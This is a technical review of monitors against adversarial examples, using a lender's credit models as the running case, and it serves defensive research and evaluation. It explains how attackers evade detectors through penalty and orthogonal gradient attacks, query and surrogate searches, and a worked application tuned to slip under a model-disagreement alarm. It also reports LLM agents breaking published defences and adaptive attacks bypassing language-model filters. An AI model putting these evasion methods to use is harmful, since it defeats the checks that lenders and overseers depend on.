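# Monitoring for adversarial examples: anomaly detection, benchmark-model comparison and sensitivity analysis

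## Adversarial examples and the monitors proposed against them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into cats and dogs, emails into spam and ordinary mail, or loan applications into those to approve and those to refuse. In machine learning, a training algorithm fits the sorting rule to past cases with known answers. The trained model then computes a score for each new input, which one can usually read as a probability, and compares it with a decision threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, an email that scores 0.97 for spam goes to the junk folder.

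An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the model give a wrong output they want. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) prefer a wider definition that includes any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether altered or made from scratch. Their definition is reasonable because the danger comes from the adversary who supplies the input, not from anything special about the input itself. Most experiments, though, start with an ordinary input and alter it.

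The classic case is a photograph. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a picture by shifting its pixel values by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference. Their method works out, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error, and then moves every value by the same tiny amount ε in the harmful direction:

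$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $J$ is the model's error, and $\nabla_x J$ contains the slope of $J$ with respect to each pixel value. The size of ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make.

Such small changes can matter because they add up. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs and the average weight has size $m$. Moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though each change stays invisible. A colour image 224 pixels square holds about 150,000 numbers, so with $\epsilon$ at 0.007 the shift is more than 1,000 times $m$. For a loan form with 28 fields, it is about 0.2 times $m$. To shift a weighted sum much through a loan form, an attacker has to change a few fields by amounts large enough for anyone to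 notice.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) defines how noticeable an attack on tabular data is. In its example, a loan applicant who expects to be refused fills in false information. A loan officer will check the salary but probably not the number of pets, so the applicant leaves the salary mostly alone and lies about the pets. The paper multiplies the change in each field by that field's importance to an expert, and defines the attack's visibility as the length of the resulting vector. Its algorithm searches for a change that flips the decision while keeping visibility low. On four credit datasets it flipped the decision almost 95% of the time, with one dataset lower at 86%. The experiment favoured the attacker by letting any numerical field move within its observed range, including fields an applicant could not really alter, and by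 using each field's correlation with the outcome in place of the expert's judgement.

### A lender with two models

Suppose a lender uses a boosted-tree model to estimate the risk that an applicant will default. The model adds up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The lender approves an application when the estimated risk is 5% or below. This is the complex model, which is accurate but hard to inspect. The lender also keeps a logistic regression, which is easy to inspect because it multiplies each field by a fixed weight, sums the results and converts the sum into a probability. It scores the same applications and serves as the benchmark model, a trusted check on the complex model's scores.

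A decision tree splits at fixed cut-offs, so a small change in the inputs can make the complex model's estimate jump, while the logistic regression's estimate barely moves. An applicant who reports an income of 40,100 instead of 39,900, for example, may cross several cut-offs at once. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar illustration from fraud detection, where a fraudulent payment passes as legitimate once its amount changes from 100 to 101 euros. An adversarial example against the lender might lower the complex model's estimate for an applicant from 8% to 4%, while the benchmark model's estimate stays near 8%.

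### Three kinds of attacker

Much of the confusion about monitoring comes from treating very different kinds of attackers as the same. Most of the research is about attackers who change pixels imperceptibly, but others misstate or rearrange facts on a form, or copy the profile of a real customer.

Gilmer and colleagues asked which attackers exist outside the laboratory, and sorted them by what the attacker may submit:

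- Under *indistinguishable perturbation*, the attacker starts from a given input and must change it so slightly that no human could tell.
- Under *content-preserving perturbation*, the changes may be obvious as long as the content survives. A pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or re-film a screen, and the viewers won't mind.
- A *non-suspicious input* can be anything that a human would take for real, such as a disguise that gets a banned person past both the cameras and the guards.
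- A *content-constrained input* has to carry a payload. Spam must still advertise and malware must still run.
- An *unconstrained input* can be anything at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to follow the first of these rules, which is the closest to what most defence papers assume, and found no compelling case. The usual example in the literature is a stop sign with subtle markings that fool a self-driving car. They point out that an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model gets an ordinary input wrong. In the lender's case, this would be a risky applicant whose risk the complex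 model already underestimates. A monitor that looks for signs of tampering would find none, because the attacker hasn't altered the input.

The form-filling attacker is more plausible, and probably fits best under the non-suspicious rule, which allows the application to contain anything an underwriter would accept. Not all of it has to be false. For example, an applicant could apply on a Tuesday because Tuesday applications score well. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) groups the fields of a loan application partly by how much effort it takes to change them. Changing an email address, or the weekday and hour of the application, takes almost no effort. Changing an outside agency's credit score takes more, but applicants can raise it by "piggybacking", getting themselves added to the account of someone with a good credit history. The paper models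 piggybacking as raising a score $x$ to $(x+1)/2$, halfway to the maximum of 1.

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) tested the gradient-based attack described above on nearly 400,000 loans from the lending platform Lending Club. The attack could change only what an applicant could plausibly manipulate: income, debt-to-income ratio, two measures of revolving credit, the loan's purpose and the postcode. The study measured the damage by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen good loan above a randomly chosen bad one. For logistic regression, AUC fell moderately, from 0.904 to 0.862. When the attack was tuned with every field open to change, the same perturbation budget lowered AUC to 0.78, and a stronger, repeated version of the attack lowered it to 0.74. Much of the harm in unrestricted experiments therefore seems to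 come from fields that applicants do not control.

Lenders can also refuse records that break an integrity constraint, a rule that every valid record must satisfy. For example, the loan term must be one the lender offers, and total debt must equal the sum of the separate debts. These checks are easy to run and catch careless attacks, but they miss attackers who know the rules and follow them.

The profile-copier, who submits values that belong, or could belong, to a genuine good customer, gives a monitor the least evidence. The form-filler may end up with an odd combination of values. Fraudsters try something similar to profile-copying with faces. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification in the second half of 2020, some using images or videos of other people.

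### What the attacker knows, and how to grade a monitor

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge, including the training data and the model's architecture. For the lender, this could be a former employee with copies of both models. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, like a broker who sends in many applications and notes which ones succeed. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls somewhere between these, like that of an applicant who knows the lender uses boosted trees and has similar loan data to practise on.

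Black-box attacks can be effective. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) reports success rates often above 95% for black-box attacks on tabular models, including models for credit-card approval. A black-box attacker can also use the answers from a lender's model to train an imitation, called a surrogate model, and then attack the surrogate. The resulting attack may transfer, meaning that it also fools the original model. Of the 61 tabular attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues catalogued, 32 were black-box, 23 white-box and 6 grey-box.

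A monitor computes an alarm score for each input and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold, which is separate from the threshold used to decide the loan. The monitor's detection rate is the share of successful adversarial examples it flags; attacks that fail to fool the model don't count. Its false alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs it flags. If a monitor flags 80 of 100 successful attacks and 20 of 1,000 honest applications, its detection rate is 80% and its false alarm rate is 2%. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduce either, so a detection rate means very little without the false alarm rate. How many alarms are genuine also depends on how rare attacks are.

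### Hall's proposals

*Proposals for model vulnerability and security*, a 2019 O'Reilly article by the machine-learning practitioner Patrick Hall, sets out defences for models like the lender's. It covers linear and tree-based models trained on fixed datasets, and describes six kinds of attack, from tampering with training data to impersonation. It recommends four kinds of monitoring against adversarial examples.

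*Anomaly detection* flags unusual inputs. Hall's tool for this is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress ordinary records and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar records badly, so the size of the error can serve as an alarm score.

A trusted *benchmark model* scores each new input alongside the complex model. When their predictions differ by too much, the organisation uses the benchmark model's prediction or sends the case to a person, and records the incident.

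*Activation analysis* means monitoring the model's internal parts. Hall repeats a colleague's example in which one leaf of a random forest (an end point of one of its trees) holds 0.1% of the training data, then receives 75% of the live cases in an hour.

*Sensitivity analysis* starts before an attack. The organisation varies the inputs to its own model, notes which values or combinations make its predictions change sharply, and then screens live data for them.

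The article adds ordinary security measures, such as stricter authentication and limits on how many predictions one user can request. Hall treats impersonation as a separate attack with partly different remedies, which seems right because a copied profile is not an anomaly. The main separate remedy is to count suspiciously similar records.

Hall calls the article a brainstorm, disclaims any expertise in security and describes the solutions as tentative. The article reports no tests, and gives no detection rates, false alarm rates or figure for how much disagreement between two models is too much. Some of the reasoning is also open to question. Hall first proposes anomaly detection against a different attack, in which an insider plants a secret trigger such as an age of 0 combined with 99 years at the same address, and then applies it to adversarial examples, which need not look strange. The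 case for benchmark models rests partly on the suggestion that interpretable models are harder to hack because their workings are visible, but visible workings also help the attacker. The attack of Goodfellow and colleagues is exact for logistic regression, because the signs of the weights directly give the most damaging change. When they tried it on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s, with a budget of 0.25 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

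Later research on tabular attacks has done little to fill the gap. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 19 tested their attacks against a defence. That defence was nearly always a hardened model, and only one study tested its attacks against a detector.

### Detecting an attack and resisting it

The main alternative to a monitor is a hardened model, which must return the right answer even when the input has been altered. The usual method is adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs with their correct labels to the training data but lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened image models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the most robust model classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack, while the best ordinary model reached 99.5% on unaltered images. A monitor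 leaves the model and its accuracy unchanged, but it raises false alarms that someone has to handle. NIST judges detection to be similarly challenging to hardening a model, even though a monitor only has to flag an altered input, not classify it correctly. None of the three defences NIST lists as having held up is a detector.

One result from the credit study suggests why detection can look promising in tests and may still fail. After training on attacked applications, the neural network of Niewzwaag and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.952 to 0.959 on applications attacked in the same way, compared with 0.903 for the ordinary network on untouched ones. An attack shouldn't make borrowers easier to judge, so it probably left a recognisable trace that the network learned to use. The protection carried over only weakly to a cruder attack that pushes fields to their extreme values. Gilmer and colleagues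 argue more generally that a defender can collect examples and learn to spot them if the attacker commits to a method first, but has no fixed pattern to learn if the attacker moves second and builds each input around the defender's system. This leaves open whether the monitors Hall proposed still work when the attacker knows they are there.

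## How an attacker takes a monitor into account

An attacker who knows about a monitor needs an input that makes the model give the wrong output while keeping the alarm score low. Suppose the lender's monitor uses the gap between the two models' risk estimates as its alarm score, and flags an application when the gap exceeds 2 percentage points. An altered application that scores 4% on the complex model and 8% on the benchmark model has a gap of 4 points and raises an alarm. But the lender approves any application that scores 5% or less on the complex model, so one that scores 5% on the complex model and 7% on the benchmark gets the loan, and its gap of 2 points doesn't raise an alarm.

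In symbols, let $f$ be the model, $t$ the output the attacker wants, $s$ the alarm score and $\tau$ its threshold. Starting from an input $x$, the attacker looks for an $x'$ that satisfies

$$f(x') = t, \qquad s(x') \le \tau, \qquad \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon$$

The third condition is the perturbation budget. The same conditions work for any monitor, because $s$ can be an autoencoder's error, a gap between two models or any other numerical score. A second monitor adds a fourth condition. An ordinary attack leaves out the condition on $s$, so a detection rate measured with ordinary attacks applies only to attackers who don't know the monitor exists.

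### Searching with gradients

The standard search method is projected gradient descent. It repeats the small step of Goodfellow and colleagues' attack many times, recomputing the slopes each time, and trims any change that goes over the budget. The method needs a single quantity to reduce, so attackers usually add the alarm score to the attack loss as a penalty:

$$\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le \epsilon} \; L(x') + c\,\max\bigl(0,\; s(x') - \tau\bigr)$$

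The attack loss $L$ is low when the model gives the output the attacker wants. The penalty is zero when the input passes the monitor, and otherwise grows as $s$ rises further above $\tau$. The weight $c$ sets how much avoiding the alarm matters compared with fooling the model.

Choosing $c$ is hard. If $c$ is too small, the search can settle on an input that fools the model but sets off the alarm, and if it is too large, on one that passes the monitor but doesn't fool the model. Some tests don't tune $c$. The published test attack for *USAD* (2026), a statistical detector, subtracts the unweighted detection statistic from the attack loss, which amounts to fixing $c$ at 1.

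Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, attribute the difficulty to what they call perturbation waste. Many attacks penalise the alarm score itself, without the cut-off at $\tau$, so the search keeps lowering a score that already passes and has less of the budget left for fooling the model. A value of $c$ that suits the end of the search may also be wrong at the start. The two gradients can also point in nearly opposite directions, so each step towards fooling the model undoes the previous step towards a lower alarm score. Some conflict between them is expected, because a useful detector's score rises as an input begins to fool the model.

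Their first remedy, selective gradient descent, drops $c$. At each step the attack checks whether the model already gives the output the attacker wants. If it doesn't, the step reduces $L$, and if it does, the step reduces $s$.

Orthogonal projected gradient descent also deals with the conflict between the gradients. Take an input with two fields, and suppose that the direction $p = (2, 1)$ reduces $L$ fastest, while $q = (-1, 1)$ reduces $s$ fastest. Their product $p \cdot q$ is $-1$, and the minus sign means that a step along $p$ raises the alarm score. The attack therefore removes the part of $p$ that lies along $q$:

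$$u = p - \frac{p \cdot q}{\lVert q \rVert^2}\, q = (2, 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1, 1) = (1.5,\; 1.5)$$

A small step along $u$ doesn't change the alarm score and still makes nine-tenths as much progress against the model as a step along $p$ would ($p \cdot u = 4.5$, compared with $p \cdot p = 5$). Once the input fools the model, the attack lowers the alarm score along a direction that doesn't change $L$. If $p$ and $q$ were exactly opposite, $u$ would be zero and the method would have no direction to step in. That is unlikely with thousands of pixel values, but it is probably a more serious obstacle on a loan form where the applicant can change only five fields.

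Bryniarski and colleagues tried both methods on four image detectors that nobody had yet broken. They assumed a white-box attacker and set each detector's threshold for a 5% false alarm rate. An attack succeeded if the classifier gave a wrong label chosen in advance and the detector did not flag the input. The table gives success rates for attacks that change each pixel value by at most 0.01, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

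| Detector | Basis of the alarm score | Success in earlier tests | Selective descent | Orthogonal descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot defence | Similarity to weaknesses planted in the model as bait | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | The network's internal activity | 13% at most | 83% | 37% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | Disagreement with a second network that receives a transformed image | 9% at most | 91% | 93% |
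| Steganalysis detector | Statistics of neighbouring pixels | 3% | not run | 99% |

With a budget of 0.031, which is more common in this research, orthogonal descent succeeded every time against all four. Even at a 50% false alarm rate, which no organisation could tolerate, the better of the two methods had success rates between 62% and 98%.

The result for Dense Layer Analysis shows that orthogonal descent isn't always the better choice. The steganalysis result is a little less direct than the others, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector with a small neural network in place of its original classifier and used only the simpler of its two sets of statistics. For the other three detectors, they used the original code or trained models. Selective descent is still used as a test, for example in the evaluation of *GeoDetect* (2026), a detector for models that match images with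 text.

### Searching without gradients

The lender's complex model changes its estimate only at its trees' cut-offs, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker therefore can't use the gradient to tell which way to change the input. The same is true of a monitor that rounds or counts things. This stops plain gradient descent, but an attacker can search in other ways.

A white-box attacker can replace the non-differentiable part of a monitor with a smooth approximation. For example, the steganalysis detector counts how often particular rounded pixel differences occur side by side. Bryniarski and colleagues wrote a smooth version of that count and used its gradients in their attack.

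An attacker can also estimate the slope by submitting slightly different inputs and comparing the outputs. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, used this approach against an image network whose designers had deliberately made its output jump with tiny changes in the input, much as a decision tree's does. At each of 100 steps, they estimated the average slope around the image from 20,000 random perturbations, or about two million evaluations per image. That is feasible on the attacker's own copy of a model but impractical through a loan application form. The attack reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained version of the network to 0.16%, compared with the 50% under attack that its designers had reported.

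Some query-based attacks need only the final decision. In the lender's case, the attacker can infer from an approval that the application passed both checks. A broker could start from an approved application and change it step by step towards a risky client's real details, keeping each change that still wins approval. The broker doesn't need to know the alarm score, or even which check caused a refusal.

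If queries are scarce, the attacker can develop the attack on surrogates, one for the model and one for the monitor, using gradients or a gradient-free method such as particle swarm optimisation. The attack may then fail when transferred to the real model and monitor. According to Tramèr and colleagues, success depends heavily on how closely the surrogate resembles the target, and even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Two networks with the same architecture can differ considerably inside if they were trained from different random starting values.

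An attack that evades one detector can also evade others. The attack used to test *SpaNN* (2025), which detects adversarial patches (altered regions of an image, like stickers), also evaded rival detectors it had not targeted. For two of them, detection fell well below the level reported in their own papers for attackers who knew about the defence.

An attacker may not need to search for an adversarial change to an image if the monitor has random parts. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined drew random numbers each time it classified an image, and it misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same unaltered image repeatedly until the defence misclassified it. If the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 succeeds is 64% to 88%. The defender can fix this by averaging over more draws, but that makes every prediction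 slower.

### Weak tests and credible ones

In their developers' own tests, attacks on the four detectors in the table succeeded at most 13% of the time. The later success rates came from a better attack, a pattern found throughout the field. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) traces it from Carlini and Wagner's evasion of ten detectors to a 2018 study in which seven of nine defences owed their apparent strength to misleading gradients. A defence with misleading gradients still has adversarial examples, but the usual search can't find them.

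Tramèr and colleagues note that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and circumvented every one, although most had passed adaptive tests by their own developers. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how often defences fail in general. But they fixed the list before they knew the outcome, and the developers of twelve of the defences confirmed the findings.

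The most instructive case is a detector that Tramèr and colleagues expected to withstand attack. It has a separate checker for each class of image. After the classifier names a class, the checker for that class uses a score to decide whether the image belongs there. The designers' adaptive attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the scores of the checkers for all the wrong classes. Most of this effort was wasted, because only the score for the class named by the classifier matters. Tramèr and colleagues instead fixed a wrong class in advance, raised only that checker's score, and repeated this for each wrong class in turn. At a 5% false alarm rate, the system's accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%, and the accuracy of a second version fell from 55% to 37%.

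Other tests failed because of simpler mistakes. Two of the thirteen detectors check how predictions react to noise. One of these was tested by running the same attack with two standard loss functions, and the success rates were 8.5% and 32%, when they usually differ by only a few points. The gap arose because the attack code left out the sign step in Goodfellow and colleagues' formula. Some attacks were stopped after 20 to 40 steps, while they were still improving. Many tests also reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one.

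Tramèr and colleagues fixed earlier attacks by replacing them with simpler ones. One that worked on several detectors uses no penalty term. The attacker picks an ordinary image of another class and alters the input until the network's internal values match those for that image. A detector that relies on those values then has little to distinguish the altered input from an ordinary image.

Newer claims should be read with this history in mind. *SpaNN* tried seven settings of the weight on evasion, found that the attack lost its effect faster than the detector lost its detection rate, and took this as a sign of robustness. It may be, but a weighted-sum attack with a poorly behaved gradient would produce the same curve, and the test as described can't distinguish between these explanations.

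A credible evaluation tries to rule out the possibility that the attack was simply bad. The checks below draw mostly on the failures that Tramèr and colleagues document:

- The attack should aim at the detector's own alarm score, with an objective whose improvement really does bring the attacker closer to success.
- A very large budget should always defeat the system. One set of designers let the attacker change every pixel by half its range, which is enough to turn any picture uniformly grey, and accuracy still did not reach zero. That showed a broken attack.
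- More steps and more restarts should make little difference by the end.
- At least one attack should work without gradients, in case the gradients mislead.
- If the defence is random, the attack should average over the randomness.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, add that the tester should confirm that every altered input stays within the budget and fools the classifier, and should include attacks that the detector did not meet in training. When they attacked four standard detectors, each through its own alarm score, they got past them 97% to 100% of the time. They then trained a second network to check the classifier's predictions, using attacks aimed at that network. The attacks most comparable to the earlier ones got past it only 51% to 57% of the time, at a false alarm rate of about 5%. Without the training on attacks, they got past it 99.8% of the time.

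This improvement is real but depends on how the budget is measured. Those attacks limited the largest change to any single pixel value. When the limit applied to the overall size of the change instead, the attacker got past the new detector about 95% of the time on two of the three datasets. The figures of 51% to 57% are also best read as a minimum, because the listed attacks do not include selective or orthogonal descent.

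Passing a fixed list of attacks doesn't show that a defence is strong. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. AutoAttack, a popular automatic test, had covered four of the thirteen defences they studied and had only partly broken two that they broke completely. It also can't be applied directly to many detectors. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and need a person to study each defence.

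### What an adaptive attack costs now

Attacks have long needed little computing. Those of Bryniarski and colleagues took a few minutes on one graphics processor for small images and a few hours for large ones. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, found that attackers can often generate adversarial examples in linear time, meaning that the time needed grows about in proportion to the size of the task, and argues that this gives attackers a computational advantage over defenders. The harder part was the expert work of reading the defence, finding its weaknesses and writing the attack.

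Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether AI agents could replace that expert. They gave agents built on large language models the code of published image defences and asked for attacks. The best combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the tidy versions written as teaching exercises. Claude Opus 4, the best single model on the real defences, broke 30% of them.

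The preprint by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), which used slightly older models, reports where agents got stuck. It covers 51 implementations of real defences and 24 exercises, and counts a defence as broken when an attack cuts the model's accuracy to less than half its normal level. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got the defended model running for 31 of the 51 real defences, then obtained usable gradients for 22, took one attack step for 13 and extended that to a repeated attack for 11. Half of its 40 failures came before it had a working copy of the model to attack. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library. The researchers had similar trouble, starting from 211 papers with public code and getting only 46 to run.

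An attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. At a success rate of around 20% to 30%, each broken defence would cost perhaps $20 at the top of the range. The benchmark mixes detectors with other kinds of defence, so it gives no separate success rate for monitors. The researchers also don't treat each success as a definitive break, because they may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings for them.

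These results are more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the benchmark with 2026 models. Most of the recorded failures were coding failures, and coding agents have improved greatly since then, so current agents could probably do much better than 37%. Research on language models also points this way, since an AI agent in *Claudini* (2026) devised attacks on them that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences for language models, including input filters. Their adaptive attacks bypassed most of these defences more than 90% of the time.

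The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated was about fixed tools such as AutoAttack, and it still seems right for them. An agent that reads the code and revises its attack does roughly what Tramèr and colleagues said a person had to do. Its target also no longer has to be a neural network. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) used language models to attack three malware classifiers, including one built from boosted trees like the lender's, with at most ten attempts for each adversarial example.

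## Anomaly detection on inputs and on the model's internal activity

An anomaly detector learns what ordinary inputs look like and gives a high alarm score to inputs that differ. It needs no examples of attacks, so it can suit an organisation that has never detected one. Some detectors score the input, and others score the activity it causes inside the model.

### Scoring the input

Integrity constraints give the simplest alarm score. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) turns each constraint into a penalty that is zero when a record satisfies it and grows as the record moves further from satisfying it. If open accounts cannot outnumber total accounts, the penalty is max(0, open − total), so a record with 12 open accounts out of 10 has a penalty of 2. If the lender offers terms of 36 and 60 months, a term of 41 months has a penalty of 5, its distance from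 the nearest permitted value. The score is the sum of the penalties, and any score above zero raises an alarm. An honest application can trigger an alarm only through a data-entry error or a badly written constraint.

An isolation forest can also flag records that are possible but odd. It builds many trees from small random samples of past records, and each tree splits its sample at random cut-offs in random fields until every record is separated from the others. Outlying records usually take fewer splits to separate than records with many close neighbours. If a record takes $h$ splits on average, and $c$ is the typical number for a sample of that size, its score is $2^{-h/c}$. For samples of 256 records, $c$ is about 10.2, so a record that takes 4 splits scores 0.76 and one that takes 12 scores 0.44.

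Hall's tool, the autoencoder, forces each record through a narrow middle layer that cannot hold all its details. It can rebuild a record well only by relying on regularities in the training data, such as people with higher incomes asking for larger loans. The alarm score is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the $n$ fields of a record $x$ and their rebuilt values $\hat{x}$:

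$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2$$

Suppose an autoencoder handles three fields, each scaled from 0 to 1: income (1 means 100,000), debt-to-income ratio and loan amount. The alarm threshold is 0.01. Three applications with invented values might score as follows.

| Application | Values | Rebuilt values | Alarm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, income 39,900 | 0.399, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.380, 0.32, 0.36 | 0.00029 |
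| Altered, income 40,100 | 0.401, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.380, 0.32, 0.36 | 0.00031 |
| Altered, income 95,000 | 0.950, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.700, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.029 |

The autoencoder flags the big lie, because people who earn 95,000 rarely apply for such a small loan. It misses the small lie, even though that is the one that crosses several cut-offs in the lender's boosted trees, because it has no information about where those cut-offs are. An isolation forest is likely to miss it too, since its own random cuts will rarely fall between 39,900 and 40,100. Both methods measure how unusual an application is, which may have little to do with whether it exploits a weakness in the model.

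### Scoring the model's internal activity

Detectors that measure internal activity are closer to where an attack takes effect. A neural network converts an image into successive lists of numbers, called features, and in the later layers, images of the same class usually end up near each other. The defender stores the features of some ordinary images as reference points and measures how far each new image lies from them. *GeoDetect* compares four common ways to do this:

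- The nearest-neighbour score is the average distance to the $k$ closest reference points.
- Kernel density places a small bell curve on each reference point and adds up their heights at the new image's position. A low total raises the alarm.
- The Mahalanobis distance is $\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$, where $z$ holds the new image's features, $\mu$ is the average of the ordinary ones and $\Sigma$ records how they vary together. If one feature ordinarily varies by 10 and another, independent of it, by 1, a shift of 10 scores 1 in the first and 10 in the second.
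- Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how quickly reference points accumulate with distance from the new image.

For the last of these, let $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be the distances to the $k$ nearest reference points and $r_{\max}$ the largest of them. The estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}} = \frac{k}{\ln(r_{\max}/r_1) + \dots + \ln(r_{\max}/r_k)}$$

Distances to the neighbours of 1, 2 and 4 give a score of 1.4, while distances of 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. The neighbours in the second example are all about equally far away, as they would be for an image outside the cluster of other images.

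A random forest has no features of this kind, but every record ends in one leaf of each tree, so the lender can count how many records reach each leaf. In Hall's example, the lender would expect 1 of the hour's 1,000 applications (0.1%) to reach a particular leaf, but 750 (75%) do. Something has clearly gone wrong, though the cause could be a broken data feed instead of an attack.

Smaller attacks are much harder to see in the counts. Suppose the forest has 300 trees with 1,000 equally full leaves each. By chance, about 1,100 of those 300,000 leaves would receive five or more applications every hour. To cut chance alarms to about one every 30 hours, the lender would have to raise the threshold to ten arrivals. An attacker who sends three similar applications an hour would then usually go unnoticed. A leaf count also gives no information about a single application, so Hall's version of activation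 analysis detects only floods of similar applications.

### The assumption that attacks look unusual

All of these scores except integrity constraints rely on the assumption that attacks lie away from ordinary data. *GeoDetect* states this assumption explicitly in a theorem. Suppose that the features of every clean image lie within a distance $\alpha$ of some surface, and that those of an attacked image lie more than $3\alpha$ from it. Then the attacked image is, on average, further from a randomly chosen clean image than another clean image would be.

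The paper's premise already assumes much of its conclusion. The paper derives that premise by modelling an attacker who pushes the features as far as possible from the clean distribution, but an attacker who knows about the monitor would want to keep them close to it. A point can also be off the surface without being far from the points on it. If ordinary features lay on a circle of radius 1, the centre would be 1 away from all of them, while the points on the circle would be about 1.27 away from each other on average.

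The paper's own measurements include an exception, an attack on TCL (a model that combines images and text) for which the nearest-neighbour score had an AUC of only 33% to 34%. AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 50%. In about two-thirds of comparisons, then, the attacked image was closer to its neighbours than the clean one was, even though the attack was not designed to evade the detector.

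### Ten detectors in 2017

This kind of monitoring reached its turning point when Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. They ran the tests on MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. They first simulated an attacker who didn't know about the detector. If the detector caught the attacks, they then simulated an attacker who knew everything about it.

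In the table, distortion is the Euclidean size of the change the attacker had to make. It averaged 2.05 for digits when there was no detector. Principal components are the directions in which a dataset varies, ordered from the most variation to the least.

| What the detector uses | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Caught 98.5% on digits | Always succeeded, with distortion of 2.26 |
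| A second network that examines the image | Caught 98% on digits | Always succeeded, with distortion of 2.31 |
| A second network that examines inner layers | Caught 81% on photographs, with 28% false alarms | Succeeded; distortion rose from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Principal components of the image | Worked on digits, found no difference on photographs | Succeeded on digits |
| A classifier that receives only the main components | Not tested | Needed less distortion than against an ordinary convolutional network |
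| Principal components of inner layers | Caught 62% on digits with 37% false alarms, and 56% on photographs with 40% | No need to test |
| A statistical comparison of whole batches | Missed batches of 100 digits and 10,000 photographs | No need to test |
| Kernel density in the last hidden layer | Worked on digits but not on photographs | Succeeded on digits, with distortion of 3.81 |
| Changes in the prediction when parts of the network switch off at random | Caught 75% on digits and 95% on photographs | Succeeded 98% of the time; distortion rose to 3.68 on digits and about fivefold on photographs |
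| The prediction after blurring the image | Stopped 80% of low-confidence attacks on digits | Succeeded with no extra distortion |

The detectors that used a second network did worst. They had caught nearly all adversarial examples from older, weaker attacks, and the one that examined inner layers caught 99% of them. But a second network has adversarial examples of its own, and the attacker can look for an input that fools both networks at once.

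The principal-component detector shows how a detector can succeed for the wrong reason. Attacked digits contained far more of the least important components than ordinary digits did, which looked like a general mark of tampering. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the blank border around each digit, where pixels are almost always exactly zero and ordinary attacks changed them slightly. An attacker who knows this can leave the border alone. Loan records probably contain similar features, such as fields that are zero for nearly everyone. A detector could score well in tests by spotting changes in these fields, then miss any applicant who leaves them unchanged.

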